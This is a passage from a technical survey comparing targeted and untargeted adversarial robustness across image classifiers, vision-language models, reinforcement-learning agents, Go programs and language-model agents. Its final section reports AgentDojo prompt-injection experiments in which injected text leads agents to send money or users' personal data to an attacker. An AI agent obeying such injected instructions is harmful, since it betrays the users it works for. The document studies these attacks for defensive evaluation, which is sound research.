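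Within each combination, Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between group-based robustness and each of three standard scores: ordinary accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. Every correlation lay between −0.4 and 0.4, which they call weak or negligible. Classifiers with similar standard scores could differ widely in how easily an attacker could make them slow a car down.

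With these correlations, the two scores would often rank classifiers differently. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, they rank two randomly chosen classifiers in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π. This probability is 37% when r is 0.4, 50% when r is zero and 63% when r is −0.4. A developer who picked among 100 copies of a network by untargeted robustness would do little better than picking at random, and would do worse at the lower end of the range of correlations.

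### Why the correlations may be so low

Copies of one network trained on the same data are unusually similar, which can hide a relationship that is strong among more varied networks. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Lin and colleagues report that the standard scores varied less than group-based robustness did in most combinations.

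The size of the effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose that group-based robustness rises in a straight line with untargeted robustness, apart from other influences whose size stays the same. Let ρ be the correlation across a varied set of classifiers, and u the spread of untargeted robustness among the 100 copies divided by its spread in the varied set. The correlation among the copies is then

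$$r=\frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation across classifiers of different kinds (ρ) is 0.9 and the copies have a fifth of the wider spread, the correlation among the copies (r) is only 0.38. That is within the range that Lin and colleagues found, even though a ρ of 0.9 would make reversals fairly rare between classifiers of different kinds, at about 14% of pairs. Lin and colleagues calculated correlations only within each combination, so their figures don't show how well untargeted robustness would guide a choice between two designs or two defences.

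A narrow range can't fully explain the negative correlations, because it pulls a positive correlation towards zero but doesn't turn it negative. With 100 copies, chance can easily produce a correlation of −0.1 or −0.2 but is unlikely to produce −0.4. The choice between copies also matters in practice, because a developer who trains a network several times could keep the copy with the best group-based robustness and lose little on the other scores, which hardly vary.

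Lin and colleagues also measured group-based robustness only on signs that set or end a speed limit, but untargeted robustness on all 43 kinds. A copy might do badly on warning signs, which would lower its untargeted robustness without making it easier to slow a car down. Measuring untargeted robustness on the speed-limit signs alone would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of images and how much from the choice of errors.

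### Faces, objects and film reviews

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other datasets. For each dataset, they took one or two classifiers and varied the attacker's goal, rather than comparing many copies of a classifier.

Their face-recognition network distinguished 60 people, and the attacker could alter only a region shaped like glasses. After adversarial training, the network was 98.25% accurate on unaltered photographs and 45.43% accurate under untargeted attack. A network trained in the ordinary way was 99.80% and 9.14% accurate, respectively. They then divided the people at random into attackers and targets 75 times, with 10 to 50 people in each group, as if students were trying to pass as any of their teachers. Since face-recognition systems often have to distinguish far more than 60 people, they also ran the test on two robust ImageNet classifiers, with 60 of the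 1,000 object classes standing in for the attackers and targets.

The text classifier rated reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. An attacker might want it to rate positive reviews as neutral or worse, or to rate any review as slightly more positive than it was.

In all three settings, group-based robustness varied widely with the attacker's goal, and the standard scores sometimes fell outside its range. This is partly because any attack that achieves a specific goal also counts as an untargeted success, which makes untargeted robustness the lowest of these figures on the same inputs. The variation between goals is more informative. The same network can be hard for one set of impostors to fool and much easier for another, and a single number can't represent that difference.

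These experiments also show a weakness in drawing one target at random, as Athalye and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues all did. Lin and colleagues compared attacks aimed at one randomly chosen member of the target group with attacks that accept any member. Accepting any member multiplied the success rate by 1.04 to 2.56 on traffic signs, 1.19 to 6.22 on faces and 7.37 to 41.53 on ImageNet. A low success rate against random targets may therefore badly understate the danger when many outcomes would suit the attacker.

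The vulnerable pairs are also easy to find. In the vault scenario on ImageNet, attackers who first estimated which impersonations were most likely to work needed between 0.79% and 9.40% as many attempts as attackers who guessed at random.

### Training against the listed errors

If untargeted robustness is a poor guide to a specific harm, a developer can train against that harm directly. Lin and colleagues changed adversarial training so that the network only had to avoid the labels the attacker wanted, rather than label an altered image correctly. This allows for harmless errors, such as a bank's system mistaking one burglar for another.

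A network can resist targeted attacks by never predicting the target class. For example, a traffic-sign classifier that never answers "stop" could never be made to mistake another sign for a stop sign, and it might still be right about most signs. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on unaltered images, both overall and for the classes an attacker might try to elicit.

Lin and colleagues tested four random choices of five burglars and five staff on faces, where the burglars had to pass as three different staff members. Their headline figure, a 3.52-fold increase in group-based robustness from the new training, comes from the choice with the largest gain, where robustness rose from 25% to 89%. However, the new defence had one more round of training than this baseline. With an extra round, the older defence reached 31%, so the new method's gain over it was about 2.9 times. The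 smallest gain over the original baseline was from 73% to 84%. All these figures allow one burglar to impersonate several people. When each burglar could impersonate only one, the new defence reached between 91% and 100%.

Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. Average accuracy stayed at 98% or 99%. In the choice with the largest gain, accuracy on photographs of staff fell from as much as 97% to 92%, a difference of two photographs out of 38. The method also achieved higher group-based robustness than all 100 copies of one traffic-sign network.

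This fits Zhang and Evans's finding, from training against a cost matrix, that a network can resist a short list of errors much better than it can resist all of them. The errors have to be specified before training, however, and Lin and colleagues trained a separate network for each choice of burglars and staff. They measured group-based robustness and accuracy but not untargeted robustness, so they could not check whether the network with the highest group-based robustness also makes the most errors under attack.

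### Vision-language models

More recent experiments apply both kinds of attack to models that take an image and a written instruction and answer in words.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four such models in both ways. In the targeted test, the attacker had to make the model describe each of 1,000 images as if it were a different, randomly chosen image. A separate language model judged whether the descriptions matched. The success rates below are for attacks that could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range.

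| Model | Any wrong description | Description the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision | 99.8% | 47.1% |
| FastVLM | 99.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.7% | 20.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 95.7% | 1.6% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. The same is true at twice this budget. At half of it, only Granite-Vision and FastVLM change places, and their untargeted rates are 0.01 percentage points apart. But the untargeted rates are all so close to 100% that they barely differ between models, while the targeted rates differ by a factor of almost thirty. When attackers can ruin every system's performance, worst-case performance no longer helps to choose between systems, but targeted success still can.

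Phi-3.5-Vision's low targeted success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. The rate was 2.0% at the smallest budget and 1.6% at four times that budget. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of a badly working attack, since a much larger budget should make success much more common. Zini and colleagues used 50 steps and attacked only through the part of the model that processes images. *AdPO* (2025) reports that a 10,000-step search against an undefended version of another model, LLaVA, forced the exact output the attacker wanted in 100% of attempts, with less than a third of the smallest budget Zini and colleagues used. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that a longer search would succeed against Phi-3.5-Vision, but the history of Adversarial Logit Pairing is a good reason to try it.

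Defences can improve both scores at once. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA around an image-processing network trained adversarially at large scale. Under strong untargeted attacks, these versions answered questions about images with 11.7% higher accuracy on average than earlier defended versions, and wrote better captions. They also produced much less toxic text when an attacker paired an altered image with a harmful request, despite having no training against such attacks. A plausible reason is that both attacks pass through the same image-processing network, so making its output less sensitive to small changes in a picture makes those changes less useful for any goal.

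The scores do conflict in *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which compared versions of LLaVA with different defences. Two of these defences, TeCoA and FARE, adjust an existing image-processing network. The paper's own versions, whose names begin with Δ, use a network trained adversarially from the start, and those marked Δ² add a second stage of adversarial training for the whole model. The paper scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people. In the targeted test, the attacker tried to make the model output one of six exact messages, such as false claims about vaccines, using ten images for each message.

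| Version of LLaVA | Caption score under untargeted attack (8/255) | Answers correct under untargeted attack (8/255) | Targeted success (16/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.6 | 0.0% | 100% |
| TeCoA | 25.0 | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| FARE | 30.4 | 20.7% | 65.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 79.8 | 43.9% | 20.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 81.3 | 52.4% | 3.3% |

The same versions rank best and worst on both scores, but the order of TeCoA and FARE can differ. FARE writes better captions under attack, but attackers made it output their message in 39 of 60 attempts, against 16 of 60 for TeCoA. TeCoA is slightly ahead on question answering, so the two scores rank the pair differently only if performance is measured by captioning.

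ΔLLaVA, a version without the second stage of training, is a clearer case. Under untargeted attack, it beat TeCoA on all four test sets, with a caption score of 76.4 versus 25.0 and 41.1% of answers correct versus 22.4%. But Wang, Xie and colleagues report that targeted attacks at 16/255 succeeded more often on ΔLLaVA than on TeCoA. For one of the six target messages, an insult to the user, 90% of attempts succeeded on ΔLLaVA and 20% on TeCoA.

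These reversals are limited because they compare results at different budgets. The untargeted tests stopped at 8/255, where targeted attacks on the defended versions had at most one success in 60. The large differences in targeted success appear only at 16/255. Untargeted tests at 16/255 might have ranked the versions differently.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that TeCoA resists targeted attacks because it relies less on the image. At 4/255, where no targeted attack on a defended version succeeded, TeCoA's descriptions were already the least accurate, with an average caption score of 65.2, compared with 80.4 for FARE and 121.1 for ΔLLaVA. If an image has little influence on a model's answer, an attacker can't use it to steer the model, but a user can't get a useful description of it either. They report caption scores alongside success rates in the targeted test so that a model doesn't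 get full credit for irrelevant answers.

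## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents

Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement-learning agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next, so an attacker can steer it gradually. In most experiments, the attacker can change what the agent observes but not the environment itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that navigates by GPS. If its reported position is slightly wrong, the car may drive into a wall it would otherwise have avoided.

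At each step, the attacker sees the true state, s, and shows the agent a false one, ŝ. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the action takes effect in s. The perturbation budget ε usually limits how far each sensor reading in ŝ can differ from its true value.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains the attacker by reinforcement learning too. The method treats the trained agent as part of the environment, lets the attacker choose the false observations the agent receives, and gives the attacker the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker has to run the agent many times but doesn't need access to its internals. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an undefended agent earned a reward of 5687 without an attack, 268 under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under the learned one. The earlier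 attack made the robot stop, and the learned one made it walk the wrong way.

Yamabe and colleagues prove that the same method works for any reward the attacker specifies. A tester can therefore measure both scores with the same program by changing only the attacker's reward.

### Three goals for an attacker

Yamabe and colleagues distinguish luring attacks from reward-minimising and behaviour-targeted attacks. A luring attack tries to bring the agent to a state the attacker chose, by any path. A behaviour-targeted attack controls the agent's whole course of action, for instance by making a self-driving car slow down at a particular crossing to create a traffic jam.

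Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues proposed the luring attack in 2017, in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The attacker plans a sequence of actions that leads to a state the attacker has chosen, then falsifies the agent's observations so that it takes those actions. Later researchers lured agents with patterns on physical objects in the scene, or with one fixed alteration applied to every observation. According to Yamabe and colleagues, all these attacks require access to the internals of the agent's network.

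Luring an agent to a chosen state is the closest counterpart to a targeted attack on a classifier, because the tester only has to check whether the agent reached that state. For a behaviour-targeted attack, the tester has to score the whole run, usually by the reward the agent's actions would have earned on the attacker's task.

### Ten robot-arm tasks

Yamabe and colleagues used this score in the most thorough comparison of defences against behaviour-targeted attacks. They trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks in five opposing pairs: opening and closing a window, a drawer and a faucet, pressing and pulling a handle, and locking and unlocking a door. The attacker tried to make each arm do the opposite of what it had learned. The attack budget was 0.3 standard deviations of a sensor reading.

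The experiments compared seven training methods. PPO is a standard algorithm with no defence. ATLA and PA-ATLA use adversarial training, which alternates between training a reward-minimising attacker and training the agent to withstand it. RAD-PPO minimises the gap between the agent's reward with and without an attack. SA-PPO uses smoothing, which penalises the agent during training if a small change in its observations would change its actions. WocaR-PPO estimates the worst reward an attacker could cause and smooths mainly in the states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. TDRT-PPO, the paper's own method, smooths more strongly in the early steps of a run.

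Each agent faced six attacks, with 50 episodes per attack. One attack added random noise, and another computed the best false observation separately at each step. Two trained an attacker on the reward for the attacker's task. The last two learned from 20 recordings of the behaviour the attacker wanted, and one of these had no data on which actions the agent took. Against undefended agents, four recordings worked about as well as 20.

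The table gives the highest average reward that any attack achieved on the attacker's task, so lower figures are better for the defender. For comparison, arms trained directly on these tasks earned between 3845 and 4868.

| Attacker's task | No defence (PPO) | ATLA | WocaR-PPO | SA-PPO | TDRT-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4505 | 4270 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Close drawer | 4760 | 4858 | 4867 | 4 | 4860 |
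| Close faucet | 3409 | 4108 | 2829 | 1559 | 1789 |
| Open faucet | 3031 | 4383 | 3012 | 1763 | 1942 |
| Pull handle | 4268 | 532 | 33 | 10 | 7 |
| Unlock door | 3421 | 3277 | 1073 | 787 | 691 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 3229 | 2849 | 1687 | 765 | 1282 |

Smoothing was much more effective than adversarial training. ATLA did worse than no defence on both faucet tasks, but it reduced the attacker's reward from 4268 to 532 on the handle-pulling task and halved it on door-locking. Yamabe and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they call adversarial training ineffective in their conference slides. However, a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can't tell in advance whether ATLA will help.

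These rewards include partial credit, so they overstate how often attacks succeeded. Yamabe and colleagues also report how often the arm completed the attacker's task, but only for undefended arms. The best attack on the window-closing task succeeded every time. On the faucet-opening task, an attack with an average reward of 3031 succeeded only 12% of the time. No attack got an arm to open the drawer, although the best one earned 1556, so the fall to 378 under TDRT-PPO didn't prevent any successful attacks on that task.

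One figure for TDRT-PPO is also doubtful. The summary gives 1928 as the attacker's best reward on the handle-pressing task, but the full results list 4067 for one of the six attacks. If 4067 is right, TDRT-PPO failed on two tasks and its average rises to about 1496, which would still be better than WocaR-PPO's.

### The price of resisting the drawer attack

SA-PPO was the only method that stopped attackers from making the arm close the drawer, but it made the arm much worse at its normal task of opening the drawer. Without an attack, the arm trained with SA-PPO received a reward of 2156, compared with 4714 for an undefended arm.

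Yamabe and colleagues varied the strength of the smoothing to see whether a better compromise existed.

| Smoothing strength | SA-PPO: own task, no attack | SA-PPO: attacker's best reward | TDRT-PPO: own task, no attack | TDRT-PPO: attacker's best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4709 | 4792 | 4610 | 4660 |
| 0.1 | 4129 | 4809 | 4398 | 4592 |
| 0.2 | 2183 | 5 | 4442 | 4890 |
| 0.3 | 2156 | 4 | 4237 | 4860 |
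| 0.5 | 1952 | 4 | 4184 | 4592 |

SA-PPO became resistant to the attack at the same setting where its normal performance collapsed. TDRT-PPO kept its normal performance at every setting but never resisted the attack. A robot arm that hardly responds to its sensors is difficult for an attacker to steer, but it also can't do its job well. TeCoA, the vision-language defence, could be a similar case, because its resistance may come from relying less on the image.

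The main claim for TDRT-PPO is that it earns an average of 28.2% more reward than SA-PPO on normal tasks, with comparable robustness. The largest gain, 96.5%, was on the drawer task, where TDRT-PPO gave no protection. Without that task, the average gain falls to 20.6%. The two methods were about equally robust on the other nine tasks, apart from the doubtful figure for handle-pressing, so TDRT-PPO seems to be the better choice for most of them.

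### Why smoothing protects against unknown goals

Yamabe and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why smoothing works without any knowledge of the attacker's goal. Let G be the attacker's gain, meaning how much an attack raises the agent's average reward per step on the attacker's task. The average gives step t a weight proportional to γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Let R̄ be the largest reward that the attacker's task can pay in one step. Write π(·|s) for the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions in state s, and π_ν(·|s) for the same probabilities when attacker ν falsifies what it sees. Then

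$$\left(\frac{G}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar R}\right)^{2}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\nu(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are and equals zero if they are identical. The expectation is over the states that the agent reaches at step t when nobody is attacking.

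The proof starts from the fact that an attacker gains only by changing how often the agent takes particular actions in particular states. The attacker can't alter the world, so it can do this only by making the agent choose different actions. The proof adds up these differences step by step. A changed action early in a run affects every later state, so early steps have more weight and TDRT-PPO concentrates its smoothing there.

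The right-hand side depends on the attacker's goal only through the actions that the attack changes. If no permitted falsification can change the agent's actions, the right-hand side is zero and no attacker gains anything, whatever their goal. A defender can therefore train the agent to reduce the right-hand side without guessing the goal.

The theorem is more useful as an argument for smoothing than as a guarantee. If γ is 0.99 and the divergence is the same at every step, the right-hand side is 10,000 times that divergence. The bound is then informative only if the divergence is below 0.00005, because above that it allows gains larger than R̄, which are impossible anyway. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that TDRT-PPO has no certified guarantee, and the method's failure on the drawer task shows that this limitation matters in practice.

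Smoothing also protects the agent's own reward. Zhang and colleagues (2020), who introduced SA-PPO, had already proved that

$$\max_{s}\big[V(s)-V_{\nu^*}(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent expects from state s, V_ν*(s) is that expected reward under the most damaging attack, and B(s) is the set of false observations the budget permits. D_TV is another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and α is a constant that doesn't depend on the agent's strategy. An agent whose actions barely change under attack will therefore do well on both scores.

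Adversarial training has no such theorem behind it. It rewards the agent for coping with the attacker it faces in training, and the agent can do this while remaining sensitive to false observations that this attacker gained nothing by using.

### Looking for a rank reversal

The robot-arm results rank the defences by targeted harm elicitation. The evidence on whether worst-case performance would rank them differently is in the papers that introduced them, which used reward-minimising attacks on simulated walking robots.

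*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), which introduced WocaR-PPO, tested defences against reward-minimising attacks. On a robot called HalfCheetah, the lowest average reward under any attack was 2512 for SA-PPO, 2576 for ATLA and 4269 for WocaR-PPO. The order was the same on two other robots, Hopper and Walker2d. SA-PPO's last place seems at first to be a clear reversal, because it came first of these three defences under behaviour-targeted attacks.

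However, the compared agents differ in more than their training method. The ATLA agents match a version from Zhang and colleagues (2021) that combines adversarial training with a smoothing penalty and a network that remembers earlier observations. WocaR-PPO also had a network with memory, while SA-PPO had a plain network without it. Yamabe and colleagues gave all seven methods plain networks. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds, and their results separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the smoothing penalty and memory. The figures below are the lowest average reward across six types of attack, so higher is better.

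| Robot | ATLA, plain network | SA-PPO, plain network | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 976 | 1076 | 1224 | 1772 |
| Walker2d | 2213 | 2908 | 3219 | 3239 |
| HalfCheetah | 2170 | 3028 | 2485 | 4806 |
| Ant | 33 | 2511 | 716 | 3765 |

With plain networks, SA-PPO beat ATLA on all four robots, as it did on the robot arms. (The paper's text describes plain ATLA as better on Hopper and Walker2d, which contradicts its table.) The gap on Hopper is small, and rewards varied widely between episodes on several robots. But the figures are fairly reliable by the field's standards, because Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness. Both scores therefore rank SA-PPO above ATLA when the networks are the same.

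Two sets of experiments favour PA-ATLA over ATLA, another form of adversarial training. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced PA-ATLA, found it generally more robust than ATLA against reward-minimising attacks. In the robot-arm experiments, the attacker got a lower reward against PA-ATLA than against ATLA on eight of the ten tasks.

SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO are the pair most likely to show a real reversal. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* also compared the two defences on video games, using a different learning algorithm, DQN, and the same network design for both. Under the strongest reward-minimising attack, the WocaR agent scored 754 on BankHeist and 19.7 on Pong, while the SA agent scored 489 and 18.7. But on all ten robot-arm tasks, the attacker earned less reward against SA-PPO than against WocaR-PPO.

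A plausible explanation is that WocaR smooths the agent's policy more in states it rates as important, meaning those with a large gap between the best and worst total reward that the agent's actions there can lead to. In Pong, for example, these include the moments when the ball is near the paddle. This is a sensible way to protect the agent's reward, but it leaves the agent more sensitive at other moments, which may be just as useful to an attacker with a different goal.

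The evidence for this reversal is still indirect, because video games and robot arms differ in many ways, including what the agent observes and how much the attacker may change. The walking-robot tests also used budgets between 0.05 and 0.15, compared with 0.3 for the arms. A direct test would run a reward-minimising attack on the same arms and record how well they still did their own tasks. Yamabe and colleagues made this comparison only for PPO, SA-PPO and TDRT-PPO, and in other environments. The two smoothed agents, SA-PPO and TDRT-PPO, performed similarly and far better than the undefended PPO. On Ant, for example, the rewards under attack were 850 for PPO, 3318 for SA-PPO and 3206 for TDRT-PPO.

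The arm tasks are also poorly suited to revealing disagreement between the two measures, because each attacker's goal conflicts with the arm's own task. An arm that earns 4108 for closing a faucet almost certainly earns little for opening it. ATLA is meant to preserve the agent's own reward under attack, so its failure on the faucet tasks is probably a failure of worst-case performance as well. The attacker that ATLA trained against may have been too weak to reveal this failure.

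### Harms that the reward doesn't record

Yamabe and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a successful attack raises the reward. The reward increased with speed, but they trained walking robots to move at a moderate pace, much as a car's designer might limit its speed for safety. The attacker's goal was to make the robots go as fast as possible.

| Robot | PPO: no attack | PPO: strongest attack | TDRT-PPO: no attack | TDRT-PPO: strongest attack |
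|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3027 | 4681 | 2944 | 3425 |
| HalfCheetah | 2178 | 4023 | 1970 | 2606 |
| Hopper | 1405 | 3198 | 1310 | 2190 |

On the undefended Hopper, the attack more than doubled the reward. A tester who looked only for a loss of reward would count it as harmless, or even as an improvement. Smoothing reduced the attack's effect on all three robots, but the effect on Hopper remained large. A reward-minimising test might have found the problem if the reward had included a penalty for speeding, but the designer would have had to think of speeding in advance.

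*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that lets people specify a harm without writing a reward for it. In the paper's example, an attacker that minimises reward will lead a coin-collecting robot away from the coins but may never steer it into a bomb. With *RAT*, a person compares pairs of short clips and picks the one closer to the behaviour they want. A model learns a reward from these choices, a separate agent learns to perform the behaviour, and the attacker then falsifies the victim's observations so that the victim acts like that agent. In the experiments, a program that always answered correctly replaced the person and made between 1000 and 9000 comparisons per task.

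Bai and colleagues tested the attack on robot arms from the same benchmark that Yamabe and colleagues used, with eight tasks in each of two scenarios. In the first scenario, the attacker wanted an object moved to a place of their choosing, and the attack succeeded in 72.5% to 97.5% of episodes, depending on the task. In the second, the attacker wanted the opposite of the arm's normal task, and the attack succeeded in 77.5% to 99% of episodes. An older method that had the exact reward for the attacker's task averaged 63% in the first scenario and 24% in the second.

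These results make the failed attacks on undefended arms in the Yamabe study less reassuring. None of that study's six attacks got an arm to open the drawer, whereas RAT succeeded in 85.5% of episodes on its own drawer-opening task. The experiments differ, however. Bai and colleagues trained their arms with a different algorithm, and RAT needs access to the agent's internals, as Yamabe and colleagues point out.

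Bai and colleagues also trained agents to withstand RAT by adapting ATLA and WocaR. On each of four tasks, one of the two adapted methods had the highest average reward under attack. On the faucet-closing task, the better one averaged 2052, compared with 825 for ordinary ATLA. This suggests that training against targeted attacks can improve worst-case performance too. But their comparison of defences measures only reward, which they had criticised as too generic to capture safety requirements. It therefore doesn't show how often an attacker could still make these agents behave as the attacker intended.

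### Losing at Go

In a two-player game such as Go, the attacker can be the opponent, who plays legal moves and doesn't falsify what the agent observes. Because the game is zero-sum, the scores for worst-case performance and targeted harm elicitation always agree, but both can differ greatly from average performance.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than the best humans. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Ordinary opponents never provoke these blunders, so KataGo's results against them had not revealed the weakness. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

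In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend a Go program: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Adversarial training can therefore fail against an unfamiliar attack even when the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants. Smoothing is not an obvious alternative in Go, because a single stone can change which move is best, and a program that ignored such small differences would play badly.

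## Experiments on language-model agents under prompt injection

Prompt injection allows the cleanest comparison of the two scores because a tester can measure both in the same run, with the same agent, task and attack. In the experiments on classifiers and robot arms, the two scores often came from different attacks, budgets or networks. Neither score limits the other, though, since an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in one run.

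Most of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* or from benchmarks built on it. *AgentDojo* simulates four settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal from the same setting gives 629 security cases. In each case, the attacker's text is in something the agent has to read to do the user's task.

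Code then inspects the agent's answer and the simulated accounts. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. It measures benign utility (the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack), utility under attack, and attack success rate (here, the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted).

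Utility under attack only approximates worst-case performance, because the attacker is pursuing their own goal rather than trying to stop the agent from working. This makes little difference for a single attack. *AgentDojo* also tested texts meant only to make GPT-4o abandon its task, and they reduced utility no more than the ordinary hijacking attempt did. A persistent attacker does more damage. When the testers tried four wordings on every case and kept the worst result, utility fell from 50% to 32% and attack success rose from 48% to 58%.

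### Ten models from 2024

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 33.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 34.2% | 12.2% |
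| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

*AgentDojo* concludes from these figures that more capable models tend to be easier to hijack, and that they also complete more tasks under attack. That suggests the two scores rank models in opposite orders. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far this is true. For n systems, with d_i the difference between system i's positions in two rankings,

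$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, ranks first on utility under attack but eighth on resistance to hijacking, a difference of 7. The squared differences for the ten models add up to 228, which gives a correlation of −0.38.

The rankings by utility under attack and by resistance conflict, but only weakly. They disagree on the order of 28 of the 45 possible pairs of models, and two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 22. With ten models, chance could plausibly explain any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65. Claude 3 Opus is the main exception to the pattern, as it ranks second on utility under attack and third on resistance. Resistance conflicts much more strongly with *benign* utility, with a correlation of −0.79.

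### Why weak agents look safe

The likely reason is the same lack of capability that kept the success rate of attacks on Command-R+ so low. A hijacked agent still has to carry out the attacker's task, which can take up to twenty steps.

Even a capable agent may complete only part of an attack. In the travel setting, one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the attack success rate is 0%, but it often did one of the two. If the agent emailed the information but didn't book the hotel, the run would count as a failed attack.

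Comparing models of similar ability removes much of this confound, and the two scores then mostly agree. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B have almost the same benign utility, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on both scores under attack. Claude 3 Opus likewise resisted hijacking far better than GPT-4o and completed slightly more tasks. Controlling for benign utility across all ten models changes the correlation from −0.38 to +0.42. Ten models are too few to put much weight on that figure, but it suggests that the reversals come more from differences in ability than from any conflict between keeping to the task and resisting the attacker.

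A tester could also give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, and then count only the attacks whose goals the agent can carry out. *AutoDojo* took the cruder approach of excluding the office setting, which has long documents, after finding that agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases in that setting.

### Newer models

The conflict between the scores has mostly disappeared in more recent models. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested ten such models on AgentDojo tasks with seven fixed wordings of the attack. The figures below are for agents without added defences.

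| Model | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 88.8% | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.1% | 32.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.4% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 63.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 50.3% | 14.6% |

The correlation between the two rankings is +0.33, and they order 18 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite ways. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the top two on both scores. Most of these models are capable of carrying out an attacker's task, so a low attack success rate is less likely to reflect incompetence. Attack success now varies more with the developer than with ability. The rate is 1.5% or below for both Claude models and above 80% for both Gemini models.

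Other comparisons cover fewer models but also show no general conflict. For the five models that *AutoDojo* tested without a defence, the correlation is +0.6 under AgentDojo's standard attack. For the four models in *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), it is zero.

Attack success rates can be safely compared only within a study. The same attack hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 58.6% of the cases in *AutoDojo* and 19.6% of those in Lee and colleagues' study. *AutoDojo* left out office tasks, which explains only part of the gap. Even if it had included them and every attack on them had failed, its successes in the other three settings would amount to 24% of the cases that Lee and colleagues ran.

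Stronger attacks can also change which model looks safer. Under the fixed wordings, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked much safer than GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues then had two automated attackers and seven human experts search for better attacks, with the experts spending 144 hours on the banking tasks. At least one of the attacks they found worked in 97.6% of banking cases for Haiku and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 mini.

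### Hijacked runs that count as useful

*AgentDojo* defines utility under attack to exclude runs with harmful side effects, so under that definition, utility under attack and attack success cannot add up to more than 100%.

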